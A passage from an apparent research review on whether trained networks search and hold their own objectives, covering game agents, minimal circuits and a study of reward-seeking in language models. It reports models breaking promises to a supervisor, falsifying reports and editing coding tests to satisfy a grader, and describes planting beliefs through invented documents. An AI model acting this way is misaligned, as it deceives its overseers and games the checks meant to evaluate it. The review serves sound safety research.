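*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) uses an experimental design that could help settle the question. It varies the tactical guidance that AlphaZero agents receive during training, and separately switches guidance on or off when they play. This distinguishes habits stored in the weights from behavior that the guidance supplies during play. A test of depth caps could vary the cap in the same two ways, but it would also have to measure planning inside the networks, because stored habits could produce the same moves as planning. A cap added only after training can't change what the network has already learned.

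### Evidence of search

Training produced all the networks discussed here, so they meet the first part of the definition. The evidence that they search varies much more from network to network.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Later chess networks played better from stored knowledge than this suggests, although they learned from the results of other programs' searches. Leela's network looks ahead along several lines of play, but researchers have not shown that it chooses between them by comparing their outcomes.

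The Sokoban network comes closer, because it builds several paths and drops those that fail. Bush and colleagues describe their own evidence as suggestive of search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues leaned against search, with low confidence. They found no value attached to each plan, and extra thinking time did not help most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions. Such tests could miss the search because the network seems never to score complete plans, according to their later account of its weights.

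Language models can write out a search in text. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports on models trained on written records of A* solving mazes. The records list the positions still to explore, the distance travelled to reach each one and an estimate of the distance left. Models trained on these records did much better than models trained only on the solutions, at every level of training compute tested. Both the search and its criterion are readable, but people put them in the training data, so the result doesn't show that models develop search without being taught.

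A cap on thinking tokens would severely restrict this kind of search, because the search record can grow exponentially with the number of choices at each step, while the solution grows in proportion to its number of steps.

The evidence that language models plan within a single forward pass is much weaker, as the star-graph tests showed. Some researchers have argued that transformers are already mesa-optimizers because they can fit a linear regression to examples in the prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues don't count this as agentic, since the network isn't choosing actions.

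### Evidence of an internal objective

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, partly because they see its path channels as a kind of learned value function. The positive and negative numbers in these channels seem to measure how good possible moves are as well as record the plan.

This interpretation is reasonable, but the objective is still an inference. Because the same numbers store the route and help to choose it, a high number could mean that a push is good or just that it is on the current route. Changing what the network internally treats as a target, while leaving its path channels alone, would give clearer evidence. If the network then built new routes to the altered target, the goal would be separable from the plan.

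Taufeeque and colleagues also report that this learned value differs from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the path channels don't record a path's length. They call the difference benign, and the agent usually takes short paths anyway. This is very different from the red-door example, where the agent would pursue the wrong thing.

In the forgotten puzzles, Leela usually played a move that scored lower than the correct one on the network's output for predicting the game's result. This is some reason to doubt that the output is an internal objective, though it might look like one. The estimates came from separate forward passes, so the network may not have had them when it chose its move. They still show that a network can contain a good estimate of value without acting on it.

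### Language models that follow the grader

The best evidence about learned objectives in language models comes from work by Apollo Research and OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models engage in *reward-seeking*, which means acting on their beliefs about the *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

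The researchers therefore changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented news articles, company memos and other documents that described a grader that preferred one thing and developers who preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them. If the copies' behavior differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the model was following the grader.

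The grader and developers had to have opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned what one group wanted often assumed that other groups wanted it too. If the information had been in the prompt, a capable model might also have recognized the test and chosen the answer that made it look good.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it did not show that the user-pleasing version favored users over graders. The researchers suspect that this version had not learned its preference well.

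They then tested four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Most tests concerned harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models followed the grader more as training went on. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other groups, such as users and leadership.

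A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise and fail the task or break it and succeed. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
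| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | about 68 |

The 87% was close to the late model's rate before the researchers changed its beliefs. The large effect came from the other copy, which believed the grader rewarded honesty and mostly kept its promise. In a second test, where the models could falsify reports to regulators, the late model again responded much more strongly than the early one.

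Training that rewarded cheating also strengthened the tendency to shift toward the grader's preference. Redwood Research had trained two models in a setting where they learned to pass coding tests by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, it rose from 2 to 15.

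These experiments show that a model's belief about what the grader rewards can control its behavior, but not that the model searches, because it could follow the grader by habit without comparing plans. Evidence from inside other models suggests that a model can represent the grader internally as a target. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that changing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader altered the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

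It is less clear that such a model's objective differs from the one used in training. A model that seeks high scores may be pursuing something very close to the base objective. The conflict in the promise test is between that objective and what the developers wanted, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as a separate problem, though the result could be just as bad for the developers.

The experiments also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect a later goal, because both would behave the same way in these tests. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. Only the second kind of model needs a goal that extends beyond the episode.

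The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The method also assumes that the invented documents changed only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models' behavior on unrelated tasks before and after.

### Reasons to doubt inner search

One argument for expecting inner search is that search is compact. A method that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, and training tends to favor simple solutions. But short programs can be very slow. A program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order takes only a few lines, but needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. A network has a fixed amount of computation per pass, so sceptics expect training to produce heuristics that give good answers immediately.

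The 2024 Sokoban study offers some support for this view. Late in training, the benefit of extra thinking time slowly declined on medium-difficulty levels but stayed roughly constant on hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network had developed better heuristics for the easier levels. But the same network shows that search can take little compute. It has only 1.29 million parameters and extends paths on every square at once, without listing complete routes one by one. The argument about compute is therefore stronger against exhaustive search than against search in general.

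Another objection is that real networks may use a messy mixture of methods. A chess master with one second to move relies on patterns learned over years, perhaps with a little calculation. An ordinary transformer can't run a layer again within a pass, so it would need a separate copy of each search step in successive layers, which makes a neat search routine an inefficient use of its weights. Leela's network is consistent with a mixture of methods, since different attention heads matter in different kinds of positions.

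If this is right, networks may gradually acquire more of a mesa-optimizer's abilities, without any clear point at which they become one. Inspectors who looked for a separate search module would probably not find one. Looped models weaken the objection. A mixture of heuristics could get around a depth cap as effectively as a neat algorithm if it accounts for the same distant consequences.

Another criticism is that the focus on search is too narrow. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature by responding to the current reading, without comparing plans. A network could similarly steer toward a distant outcome by choosing an action at each step that proved useful in training. The capped agent in the corridor example did this when it followed rising values to an exit far beyond its search depth.

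Control of this kind may be less dangerous than search, since the agent might be unable to devise a strategy for a situation that its training didn't cover. But the difference is smaller for agents that learn during a task. An agent trained on many pairs of slot machines can learn to try both machines and then stay with the one that pays more. It adapts to each new pair without search or any change to its weights. With more varied training, the same ability could extend to much less familiar problems.

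Hubinger and colleagues concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an unsafe goal. Finding no search inside a network would therefore not be enough to call the network safe.

### The minimal-circuit question

If search and deception both require computation, developers might hope to remove them by selecting for the most efficient network. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjectured that, for any problem, neither the circuit with the fewest gates nor the one with the least depth can be a mesa-optimizer. The intuition is that such a circuit would contain the result of a search but not the search itself.

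Storing answers is practical only when there are few possible inputs. The driver's route problem, with two possible places for each of 20 stops, involves 78 distances. If each distance is a ten-bit number, there are more than 10²³⁰ possible maps, and a table of answers would need an entry for each. A circuit of perhaps ten thousand gates could find the shortest route on any of them. The smallest circuit for this problem therefore almost certainly calculates the route, which may make it an optimizer, though one with the right objective.

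The harder question is whether the smallest circuit could have a wrong objective. One proposed counterexample uses tasks that come with their own training data, such as "learn to classify images from these labeled examples":

1. Take a set of such tasks, and consider the smallest circuit that reaches some average score across all of them.
2. Suppose this circuit works by training a new model on the data it receives and then running that model.
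3. Suppose that on at least one task, the model it finds is deceptive.
4. Combine the set into a single task that begins by drawing one of the originals at random. The expected score on the combined task equals the average score on the originals, so the same circuit is also the smallest for the combined task.
5. The smallest circuit for a single task can therefore produce deceptive behavior.

Even if the outer circuit is the smallest one that can find a model that performs well, it may not find the smallest such model. It may stop at the first one it finds, and that model may include computation that serves another goal.

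The main objection is to the second step. The smallest circuit might identify its task and apply a ready-made solution without training anything. Defenders reply that this becomes impractical when there are enough different tasks, as in the route problem. The reply is convincing for circuits with the fewest gates but less so for those with the least depth, because a circuit can look up a stored answer to a 100-bit question in roughly 100 rounds, even though the table may need up to 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

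The proof is also weak because it uses no facts about deception. It would still be valid if "deceptive" were replaced with any other property. All the evidence for danger has to come from the third step, which the proof assumes. The counterexample therefore shows how a misaligned model could survive strong pressure to save computation, but gives no reason to think that one would arise.

The question also has limited bearing on existing systems, since training does not find minimal circuits. The main implication is that even an extremely tight compute cap would not mathematically guarantee the absence of a misaligned optimizer.

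### How far the findings should move a reader

The findings support different conclusions with very different strength:

| Finding | Claim it bears on | Reasonable change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| The Sokoban agent forms plans and acts on them | Training can produce internal planning that nobody asked for | Large increase, close to certainty |
| Leela's network looks ahead in one pass | Internal planning also occurs in networks with other designs | Moderate increase |
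| The Sokoban path channels resemble a value function | Learned planners can have internal objectives | Small to moderate increase |
| Late o3 models follow the grader over developers | Training can produce models that pursue something other than what developers intend | Moderate increase |
| The same o3 results | Models have goals that extend beyond the episode | Little or no change |
| Current language models plan only a few steps without writing | Language models already form long hidden plans | Moderate decrease |
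| Hard-coded optimization reduces the need for internal search | A depth cap during training encourages internal planning | Small increase, depending on the design |

The worst case requires every part of the idea to hold in the same system. If a reader thought there was a 50% chance that a future agent would plan internally, and a 20% chance that such a planner would have a harmful goal extending beyond the episode, the combined probability would be 10%. If the game experiments raised the first figure to 90%, the total would rise only to 18%, because those experiments provide almost no evidence about the second.

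Evidence that language models plan only shallowly makes long hidden schemes less likely for now, at least in unfamiliar areas. This limit may not last as models improve and developers add loops, and it doesn't apply to reasoning that models write out. In the promise test, the late o3 model often wrote in its chain of thought that it was choosing what the grader would reward.
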